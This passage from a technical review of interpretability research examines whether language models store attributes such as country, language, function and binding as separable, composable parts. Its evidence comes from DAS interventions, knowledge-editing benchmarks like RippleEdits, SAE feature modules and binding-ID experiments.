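| Everything except that part from Tokyo | (0, 1, −1) | −2 | 4 |

The swap along u changes the language to Japanese and leaves the country as France. It would score 1.0 for both cause and isolate, and it would work on new cities that follow the same pattern. But it creates a separation between language and country that the unedited model doesn't have.

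*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* suggests removing the causally disconnected part of the direction and repeating the swap. In this example, removing that part drops the first number from u and leaves only the second. The second number is 0 for both cities, so the new swap changes nothing, which shows that the original swap's effect was an illusion. In a real model, it is harder to know which directions are disconnected.

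The table also shows one part having a larger effect than the whole, which is a warning sign. Copying everything from Tokyo lowers the lead of "French" by 4, but copying only one part lowers it by 6. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole activation. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. Here the rest, shown in the last row, raises the lead by 2.

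Tanyel and Ayvaz often found that swapping a direction trained with DAS had a larger effect than swapping the entire state. In one test, on RAVEL's questions about the language of a city, they trained a single direction in Llama-3.2-3B's final state before the output. Swapping it had the larger effect on all 100 test pairs. The usual training objective encourages this because it keeps rewarding a higher probability for the new answer even after that answer is the most likely one. When they trained DAS to match the size of the real change instead, most of the excess disappeared. Inside the network, DAS sometimes had an effect at places where swapping the entire state had no significant effect.

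These results concern the size of ordinary DAS's effect, so they don't show how much of the separation in RAVEL is artificial. But they give a reason to doubt a high cause score, since an intervention with an exaggerated effect will change more answers. A multi-task objective similarly rewards interventions that strongly favour the old answers to other questions. Researchers can check for this by reporting the effect of the whole activation alongside that of the learned part.

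This check matters even more for more flexible methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entries using non-linear transformations did substantially better at locating variables in MIB. The gain might mean that the model represents attributes non-linearly, or that the transformation learned part of the task itself. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite earlier work in which even a linear method matched the intended answers more often than the network itself answered correctly.

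The second transformer in Sun and colleagues' HyperDAS could have scored well by making an edit only when the attribute to edit matched the attribute in the question, so they hid the question's attribute from it. It still often took information from the last token of one city's name and inserted it at the second-to-last token of the other's. If an attribute had a single location, one would expect to read and change it in the same place. A version that treated both prompts alike did about as well on cities but much worse on verbs, and averaged 76.9 over all entity types.

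### Attributes that go together in the world

Country and language might be hard to separate because most pairs of cities in different countries also have different languages. A swap that changes the country therefore usually changes the language too, so ordinary DAS can learn a direction that mixes the two without lowering its cause score.

Researchers could train on pairs of cities that break the correlation between country and language. For example, Madrid and Mexico City are in different countries but share a language, and Montreal and Toronto have different main languages despite both being in Canada. If a subspace trained on such pairs changed only the country, the earlier failure would have come from the choice of data. Multi-task DAS already partly addresses the problem by penalizing changes to the language, but it still could not separate country from language.

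Correlation between attributes can't explain every failure to separate them. Huang and colleagues describe latitude and longitude as less correlated than country and continent or country and time zone, yet no method separated latitude from longitude well. Sun and colleagues also found very similar subspaces for the two. Both are measured in degrees, so a model may represent them similarly even though knowing one is little help in predicting the other.

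Alternatively, the model may store the country and the language separately but infer the language from the country. An edit that moved Paris to Japan would then change the language through this inference rather than through a shared direction. We would expect changing the country to affect the language, but not the reverse. Huang and colleagues found that editing either attribute with ordinary DAS also changed the other, which fits overlapping directions better. But this is only weak evidence, because ordinary DAS is not trained to avoid overlap.

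### Editing a fact in the weights

An interchange intervention affects only one run of the model, while knowledge editing changes the weights so that the model keeps giving the new answer. The side effects of an edit provide another test of how attributes are connected. An edit such as "the capital of France is London" should change some related answers and leave others unchanged.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test both. The questions below illustrate its criteria for the London edit:

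| Criterion | Question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Which countries have London as their capital? | The UK and France |
| Compositionality I | Who is the mayor of the capital of France? | The mayor of London |
| Compositionality II | What is the capital of the country where the Louvre is? | London |
| Subject aliasing | What is the capital of the French Republic? | London |
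| Relation specificity | What is the currency of France? | The euro |

A sixth criterion, preservation, covers relations with several values. For example, adding a sibling to a person should not erase the model's record of the person's other siblings.

RippleEdits and RAVEL can score the same result in opposite ways. In RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues expect an edit that moves Rome to France to change the language spoken in Rome too. In RAVEL, the language of Paris should stay French after an edit that moves the city to Japan. RippleEdits tests whether a model infers the consequences of a new fact, while RAVEL tests whether researchers can change one attribute by itself, so a low score on either does not mean that the model's knowledge is badly organised.

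Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods. ROME changes the weights of an MLP block to alter one fact, MEMIT extends it to many facts at once, and MEND trains a separate network to produce the update. The researchers counted only edits that had succeeded on the fact itself, and only questions that the model could answer before the edit. Average scores over all criteria ranged from 38% to 66%. For GPT-2, the percentages on four of the criteria were:

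| Method | Relation specificity | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 34.4 | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 |
| ROME | 37.6 | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 |
| MEMIT | 39.1 | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 |

The edits often failed to update facts that depended on the new one, and they also damaged most of the facts that should have stayed the same. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME in each of three models and found that the model had kept its original answer about the related fact in only 20.5–27% of them. In the rest, it gave a wrong or unrelated answer or declined to answer.

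Subject aliasing was the exception, scoring at least 86.8% in every setting. An edit to a fact about Prince nearly always applied to Prince Roger Nelson too. We would expect this if different names lead to one representation of the person, but it may also be because many aliases share a word with the original name.

Newer methods still have both problems. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, compared ROME and MEMIT with three newer methods on GPT-J, using RippleEdits:

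| Percentage of facts | ROME | MEMIT | PMET | AlphaEdit | GLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should change, and did so correctly | 60.5 | 58.2 | 58.9 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Should stay the same, but changed | 65.9 | 65.9 | 66.3 | 71.2 | 54.5 |

AlphaEdit spread the new fact better than ROME but also disturbed more facts that should have stayed the same. GLAME did best on both measures but still disturbed more than half of those facts. The paper's own method improves on earlier ones by at least 7%, but it lists related facts in advance and plans the update for all of them together, so the improvement isn't evidence that a change to one fact spreads by itself.

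### Why edits disturb other facts

The mathematics of such an edit helps explain the side effects. Let k be the input to one matrix W of an MLP block at the token "France", and Wk its output. To replace this output with a new one, v, that leads to "London", the simplest update is

Δ = (v − Wk) kᵀ / ‖k‖²

The edited matrix W + Δ turns k into exactly v. For any other input k′, the output changes by

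(k · k′ / ‖k‖²) (v − Wk)

An input perpendicular to k is unaffected. If k = (1, 0) and k′ = (0.8, 0.6), the input k′ gets 80% of the change. ROME's actual update is more elaborate but has the same basic form.

The inputs at "France" are identical in "France's capital is" and "France's currency is", so the edit adds the same vector in both cases. The currency answer stays the same only if later layers don't use this vector when completing the currency prompt. The edit therefore depends on the same separation of attributes that RAVEL measures.

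Huang, Liu and colleagues found that edits disturbed more of the facts that should stay the same when the inputs for those facts were closer to the input for the edited fact. This is a correlation, since they did not vary the closeness themselves. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) similarly proposes that unwanted ripple effects come mainly from correlations in the model's internal space.

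When editing one fact about an entity makes a model get other facts about it wrong, the facts may all depend on one representation, or the edit may have damaged the model generally. To rule out general damage, researchers would have to compare the losses with those for unrelated entities. RippleEdits does not include this comparison. After an edit to the capital of France, for instance, it wouldn't check whether the model still knew the population of Poland.

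### Why a failure to spread does not refute sharing

An edit to France's capital is meant to change one attribute of France, while the model still represents the same country. The currency should therefore stay the same whether or not the model uses one representation of France for questions about both the capital and the currency. If the edit also leaves the model's answer about the capital's mayor unchanged, that isn't enough to conclude that the model has no shared representation of France.

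The implied facts can also fail to change for other reasons. The model may store the completion of "London is the capital of" under London, which an edit at the token "France" doesn't change. To answer a question about the capital's mayor, the model has to retrieve London first and then use it to find the mayor. If the edit makes "London" a likely output without producing a full representation of the city, the second step may fail.

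In-context editing supports this reading. Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with an instruction to imagine that the new fact was true. This beat ROME by more than 10 points on average in GPT-NeoX and by 29 points in LLaMA. The models could therefore infer many of the consequences when the new fact was in the text, so ROME's lower scores are better evidence of how it inserted the fact than of whether related questions share a representation.

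A more direct test would combine a weight edit with an entity swap. Researchers could edit a model's weights so that it gives London as France's capital, then give it the question "What is the capital of Germany?" and replace its middle-layer representation of Germany with the one for France, recorded before the edit. If the model answered "London", the edit would have changed how later layers use France's representation. If it answered "Paris", the edit would have changed only what earlier layers add at the word "France", and later layers would still map the shared representation to Paris.

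## Combining concepts, and what a list of concepts leaves out

Researchers often describe an activation as a list of concepts, each with a strength. On this view, when a model completes "The currency of China is", its active features include "China" and "currency", and the activation is roughly the sum of all the active features. If these features can be used separately, researchers should be able to find "China" in some prompts and "currency" in others, then combine them in a prompt about neither.

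RAVEL tries to separate two facts about one city, whereas "China" is the entity and "currency" is what is being requested about it. The experiments on the timing of recall already suggested that models represent the entity and the request separately.

### Country and relation modules

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tested the prediction on ten countries: China, France, Germany, Japan, Nigeria, Poland, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. The three relations were capital, currency and main language. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and existing SAEs that have 16,384 features at each layer. A single SAE feature may cover only part of a concept, so they grouped features into modules:

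1. Run a prompt that gives the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, then asks for China's. At each layer, keep every feature that is among the five strongest at any token.
2. Link two features in neighbouring layers if their strengths rise and fall together across the prompt, with a correlation above 0.9. For example, strengths of 0, 0, 8 and 1 at four tokens correlate perfectly with strengths of 0, 0, 4 and 0.5.
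3. Discard features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, because they are too general to stand for one concept.
4. Treat each set of features that remain linked as one module.

The researchers then set the features of each module to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Usually only two or three modules had a large effect. Before any edit, Gemma gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the China module, its top answers were the capitals of other countries, "Madrid" (39%), "Warsaw" and "Rome". Without the capital module, its top answers were "the", "China" and "Beijing", none of them above 12%.

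The China modules from the capital and currency prompts were identical. Deng and colleagues kept only the features that appeared for all three relations in each country's final module. Similarly, each relation's module contains the features that appeared for all ten countries.

To change an answer, they set the prompt's module to zero and raised the features of another module. They did this on questions with new wording and no examples. An edit counted as successful if the model's short answer contained a correct answer for the new country, the new relation or both.

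| What the edit changes | Trials per model | Success in Gemma 2 2B | Success in Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 270 | 96% | 93% |
| Relation | 60 | 93% | 97% |
| Both | 540 | 90% | 92% |

In one of the trials that changed both concepts, the question was about China's currency, and the edit replaced China with Nigeria and currency with capital. The smaller model gave "Abuja" a probability of 70% and "Lagos", Nigeria's largest city, 25%.

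The grouping helped moderately. When the researchers used only the most influential feature for each country and relation, the smaller model's success rates were 83%, 83% and 75%. Removing the modules for some country facts left the model's answers to other country questions at or near 100% correct, so the edits didn't simply disable its knowledge of countries.

These rates are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers selected the modules by hand and chose the edit strengths that worked best on the reported trials. Raising the new country's features by 10% of their maximum activation gave the 96% success rate, but 20% gave 54% and 25% gave 22%. The researchers also built the country modules using prompts about the same three relations that the trials tested. Building a module from questions about capitals and currencies, then testing it on languages, would give better evidence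 of reuse.

### What the combination requires of the model

Editing both parts can succeed even if the model does very little to combine them. Under Chughtai and colleagues' additive account of recall, the model would answer "Abuja" simply because the Nigeria and capital modules both raise that answer's score. Deng and colleagues describe their modules in much the same way. The results therefore support the idea that the parts can be used separately, but they don't show that the model uses Nigeria to look up its capital.

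The method worked less well on other tasks. When 11 English words were translated into Spanish, French and German, changing the word succeeded in 75% of trials, changing the language in 98%, and changing both in 64%. Dumas and colleagues had found a similar separation in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2025). According to Deng and colleagues, activation patching revealed language-independent representations of concepts, so experimenters could steer the concept and the language of a translation independently.

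With verbs, edits to change the verb succeeded 48% of the time, edits to change the operation 23%, and edits to change both 19%. The operations included giving an antonym or the past tense and capitalising the word. Most failed attempts to change the operation produced irrelevant or unintelligible text, which suggests that the edits damaged the computation. These failures are therefore weak evidence about whether the model represents the operations separately.

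One failure combined concepts in an unplanned way. The prompt was a request for an antonym of "break", and the edit was meant to make the model write "Include". The model instead wrote "Exclude", the antonym of "include". The edit had replaced the verb and added the capital letter, but some of the original request for an antonym evidently survived.

### Functions and programming languages

A capital is usually one or two tokens long, so a small boost to the right word can be enough. Producing a working computer program is a harder test. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, tested whether models represent what a program computes separately from the language in which they write it. They also included strategy, by which they mean the choice between recursion and iteration. Their hypothesis is

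Z ≈ Z₀ + Z_F(function) + Z_L(language) + Z_S(strategy)

Z is part of the model's internal state after it has read a request, and Z₀ is the part of Z that all requests have in common. If the equation holds, the difference in Z between "multiply the digits" and "add the digits" should be about the same in Java as in Rust. An experimenter could then measure that difference in Java and add it to Z for a Rust request.

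Every prompt ended with the same formatting instruction. The researchers let the model read the full prompt, then blocked attention to the words that specified the task, so the model had to rely on what it had stored at the shared ending. Of 26 models, the ones strongest at coding could still write many correct programs this way. From these, the researchers chose two Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6-27B for the main tests. They also tested RWKV-7, a recurrent network, which carries information forward in a running state.

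In the transformers, the researchers edited the keys and values at the shared ending. Each attention head computes a key vector and a value vector at every token. The key helps determine how strongly later tokens attend to that position, and the value determines what information they receive from it.

The most demanding test of two factors started from a prompt that specified neither a function nor a language. To obtain a program that multiplies digits in Haskell, the researchers added two edits:

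- a function edit, averaged over languages other than Haskell
- a language edit, averaged over functions other than multiplying digits

Neither edit came from a request for that combination. The resulting program had to be in Haskell and pass six tests of its output. Christensen and colleagues report strong results for such combinations, but Pythia-6.9b, an older model trained on little code, showed no comparable effect.

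A working program is better evidence of reusable parts than a change to a single answer, because boosting a few words associated with Haskell or multiplication would be unlikely to produce one. However, the researchers tested only four functions, all of which operated on the digits of a number, and chose them because the models could write them without rereading the request. The edits also succeeded less often when the prompts used to create them were worded differently from the prompt they were applied to. The same edits mostly failed in Mistral-Small-3.2, which may store the information elsewhere.

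Adding strategy as a third factor made the task much harder. When the researchers measured iteration in Haskell and transferred it to a request for Java, one Gemma model wrote valid Java but organised the program in a way typical of Haskell. They suggest adding a correction to the equation:

Z_S ≈ Z_S(strategy) + δ(strategy, language)

The correction δ depends on both factors together, so a list with separate entries for "iteration" and "Haskell" can't represent it unless the list also has an entry for "iteration in Haskell".

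Averaging can also remove part of a concept. The researchers invented a function that adds 1 to each digit of a number before summing the digits, and showed the model an example program for it. In the larger Gemma model, an internal state taken from one example produced the right function in another language in 42 of 50 trials. When they averaged the states from several languages, the model wrote an ordinary digit sum in all ten languages. One explanation is that the model represents the ordinary sum similarly across languages, but represents the extra step in ways that partly cancel when averaged.

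To find out how separable parts could arise, Christensen and colleagues trained small transformers only to predict the next token in sequences that combined eight artificial languages with three artificial functions. In a model whose attention reached back eight tokens, combined edits succeeded 99% of the time. A model with unrestricted attention predicted the sequences almost equally well, but the edits succeeded only 9% of the time. This second model kept little information at the place the researchers edited, even when the prompt specified the right task. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a model stores reusable parts at any particular position.

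### Several lists for one activation

Being able to combine two known parts doesn't mean we can read off all the parts of an activation. Like the J-lens, most SAEs have more vectors than the activation has dimensions, so different combinations of vectors can produce exactly the same activation.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the vectors for three concepts are:

- France: (1, 0)
- currency: (0, 1)
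- euro: (0.6, 0.8)

The activation (3, 4) can be written as 3 units of France plus 4 of currency, which would mean the model represents the parts of the question, or as 5 units of euro, which would mean it already represents the answer. A method that favors shorter lists of concepts will return "euro", even if the model formed the activation by adding France and currency.

Limiting the length of a list can make it unique, but only if the vectors overlap little. Let M be the largest overlap between any two vectors in a dictionary, measured as the size of their dot product when both have length 1. A standard result guarantees that a list of k vectors is the only one of that length or shorter if

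k < (1 + 1/M) / 2

The J-space uses about 25 vectors for a typical activation in the middle layers. To guarantee that a list of 25 is unique, M would have to be below 1/49, or about 0.02. The vectors for "France" and "French" probably overlap far more than that. A list too long to meet this condition may still be unique in practice, because the condition is stricter than necessary, but there is no general guarantee.

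A further problem with learned dictionaries is that the entries on a list may depend on the dictionary as well as the model. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) cites work in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features. It also cites a study that rebuilt SAE features from a smaller set of other features.

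Even a unique list could include concepts that the text never mentions, so counting its entries would not give the number of concepts in the text. When a model reads "shark", the vectors for "whale" and "ocean" may also become active. Some of this activity may be useful, since a later question could be about where sharks live, but some may come only from overlap between the vectors.

Deng and colleagues found signs of such related knowledge in their translation task. When they replaced the module for "fish" with the module for "here" in requests to translate "fish", the model produced the words for "sea" in Spanish and German. Replacing it with the module for "run" produced a word for "river" in Spanish. The researchers suggest that other knowledge about water was still active and combined with the new word. These are isolated cases, but they show why removing a concept's module may leave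 much of its meaning in place.

The boundaries of a concept can also depend on the question. In a supplementary experiment, the researchers asked for the biological class, order or family of an animal. The module for a species was generally smallest for the question about class and grew as the question became more specific, with each larger module containing the smaller one. A list with one fixed entry for each species would leave this out. However, Gemma made mistakes on the task, and edits based on the modules worked poorly.

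### Interference between entries

Even with a fixed dictionary, raising feature j by δ changes the reading of an overlapping feature k by δ(f_j · f_k), if the vectors have length 1. Squaring these unwanted changes and adding them up over all other features gives

δ² Σ (f_j · f_k)²

Miller and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far a model's output can depart from the intended result of an edit. In their simplified linear setting, the limit has two terms, which are this sum averaged over the features and a measure of the distortion already present before the edit.

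No dictionary with more features than dimensions can reduce the sum of squared overlaps to zero. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and the SAE in their experiments has 65,536 features, so the average sum is at least 65,536/2,304 − 1, or about 27. If that sum were spread evenly over all the other features, each overlap would be only about 0.02. Such small overlaps would cause little trouble because the SAE uses 20 features at a time, but a few pairs with large overlaps could cause much more.

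The researchers therefore trained an SAE with a penalty on overlap, inserted it halfway through Gemma 2 2B so that all information had to pass through it, and fine-tuned the model around it. They then took 30 school mathematics problems about a man and swapped the feature for his name with the feature for another name. Swapping each of 12 names with each of the others gave 3,960 trials. The new name appeared in the model's answer 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty. Mathematical accuracy was about the same.

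In another example, the researchers replaced the feature for "Mike" with one that responded to aquariums. The model then wrote about "Aquaman", fitting the new concept into a position where a person's name belonged. It still correctly calculated that he wrote 624 pages a year.

The improvement in precision was less clear when the researchers compared whole answers. The share of the original text that survived the edit rose only from 76.3% to 77.3% with the strongest penalty, and fell with the two weaker ones. Miller and colleagues also acknowledge that Mike's name is irrelevant to the arithmetic. Replacing France with China in a question about capitals is a harder test of whether an edit has only the intended effects, because the answer has to change. The researchers also altered the model to fit the SAE, so the result shows that a model can work with less overlap, but not that ordinary models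 already do.

### Who lives where

Each country trial involved one country and one relation, so there was only one way to combine them. With two of each, a list of concepts becomes ambiguous. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses a text in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. A list for this text would contain Alice, Bob, France and Thailand, and it would be the same if Alice and Bob swapped places.

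Binding means keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity. When a prompt says which countries Alice and Bob live in, the people are the entities and the countries are their attributes. The model can't have learned these pairings during training, so it has to represent them in its activations.

Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model gives both members of a pair a matching tag, which they call a binding ID. At the tokens for Alice and France, the activations would be

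Alice + b_E(1) and France + b_A(1)

At the tokens for Bob and Thailand, they would be

Bob + b_E(2) and Thailand + b_A(2)

The tags for entities and attributes are different vectors, but the model treats those with the same number as a pair. When asked where Bob lives, the model looks for the country with tag 2, finds Thailand, and answers Bangkok. The same representation of Thailand could be used for anyone who lives there, because the tag is separate from it.

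The researchers tested this mainly in a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. They estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over many texts, then used it to swap the tags without changing the names or countries. If the theory is right, swapping only the countries' tags should make the model pair Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping the people's tags as well should restore the original pairs. The table shows how often the model gave the original answer, after correcting for its general preference for some answers.

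| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| People's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

With random vectors, 97–100% of the answers still matched the original text. When the researchers altered the position information so that the two people or the two countries effectively swapped places, the pairings also stayed the same, so the model didn't rely simply on word order.

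Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and binding IDs from one task also worked in others. But they found that the model used a different mechanism for one question-answering task.

The tags work only because the model keeps separate vectors at separate tokens. If it added all four vectors together, the total would be the same for both arrangements:

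Alice + Bob + France + Thailand + b_E(1) + b_E(2) + b_A(1) + b_A(2)

Even a complete list of concepts and tags would then not show who lives where unless it also recorded which entries occur together at each token.

The current-entity and prior-entity slots that Bogdan and Lindsey found can keep some information about who has which trait in a single vector, because the slots use nearly perpendicular directions. Suppose the first two numbers of an activation describe the current person and the last two describe the previous person, with (1, 0) for tall and (0, 1) for short. If the current person is tall and the previous one is short, the activation is (1, 0, 0, 1). If the current person is short and the previous one is tall, it is (0, 1, 1, 0). If both people shared one pair of directions, their descriptions would add up to (1, 1) in both cases. "Tall" therefore has one direction for the current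 person and another for the previous person, and a list of concepts that merges them under one word no longer shows which person is tall.

The order of operations raises a similar problem in programs. "Square", "add" and "digits" could describe two functions. For the number 12, squaring the sum of the digits gives (1 + 2)² = 9, while adding the squares of the digits gives 1² + 2² = 5. Christensen and colleagues included both operations in a test of four ways to modify a function. They estimated each modification from other functions, languages and wordings, then applied it to a new function. The modified program was correct in 48 to 111 of 160 trials, depending on the model. In 48 of RWKV-7's 49 failures, the program showed the intended modification but applied it incorrectly, so the model could have the right concept active without putting it in the right place.

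### How far a list can go

A list of concepts may leave out little that matters for a question like "What is the currency of France?", because the answer depends on one entity and one relation. The edits to countries and relations worked in about nine out of ten trials or more, despite overlapping features and imperfect modules. Researchers can also test each entry in a list by removing or replacing it and checking whether the result is what they would expect from the list.

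Binding isn't necessarily a problem for the idea either. Binding IDs are vectors that the model adds to other vectors, so they could be included as entries, with a separate list for each token. With 200 countries and two people, this would take 200 entries for the countries and two for the tags that mark the people. A dictionary without separate tags would need 400 entries, one for each country paired with each person. The representation would still be a sum of entries, although some entries would no longer correspond to words.

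Yet a list of concepts for every token still doesn't describe how the model compares tags, or how it decides whether to square the digits before or after adding them. Attention and MLP blocks carry out these operations on the entries in the list. The list may also omit some information. Deng and colleagues excluded frequently active features from their modules, but found in preliminary tests that removing such features made Gemma's output incoherent. They also tried their method on transcoders, which approximate MLP blocks with sparse features. For some prompts, they could remove essentially all the strongest features without changing the answer. They attribute this at least partly to information in the part of the computation that the transcoders failed to reproduce.

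Researchers could test how much a list captures by rebuilding the activation at every token of the Alice and Bob text using only the concepts listed for that token, then asking the model which two countries the text mentions and where Bob lives. If the model could name both countries but chose between Paris and Bangkok at random, the list would have preserved the countries but not who lives where. If it failed both questions, the rebuilding would have done more general damage, and the result would provide little evidence about binding.
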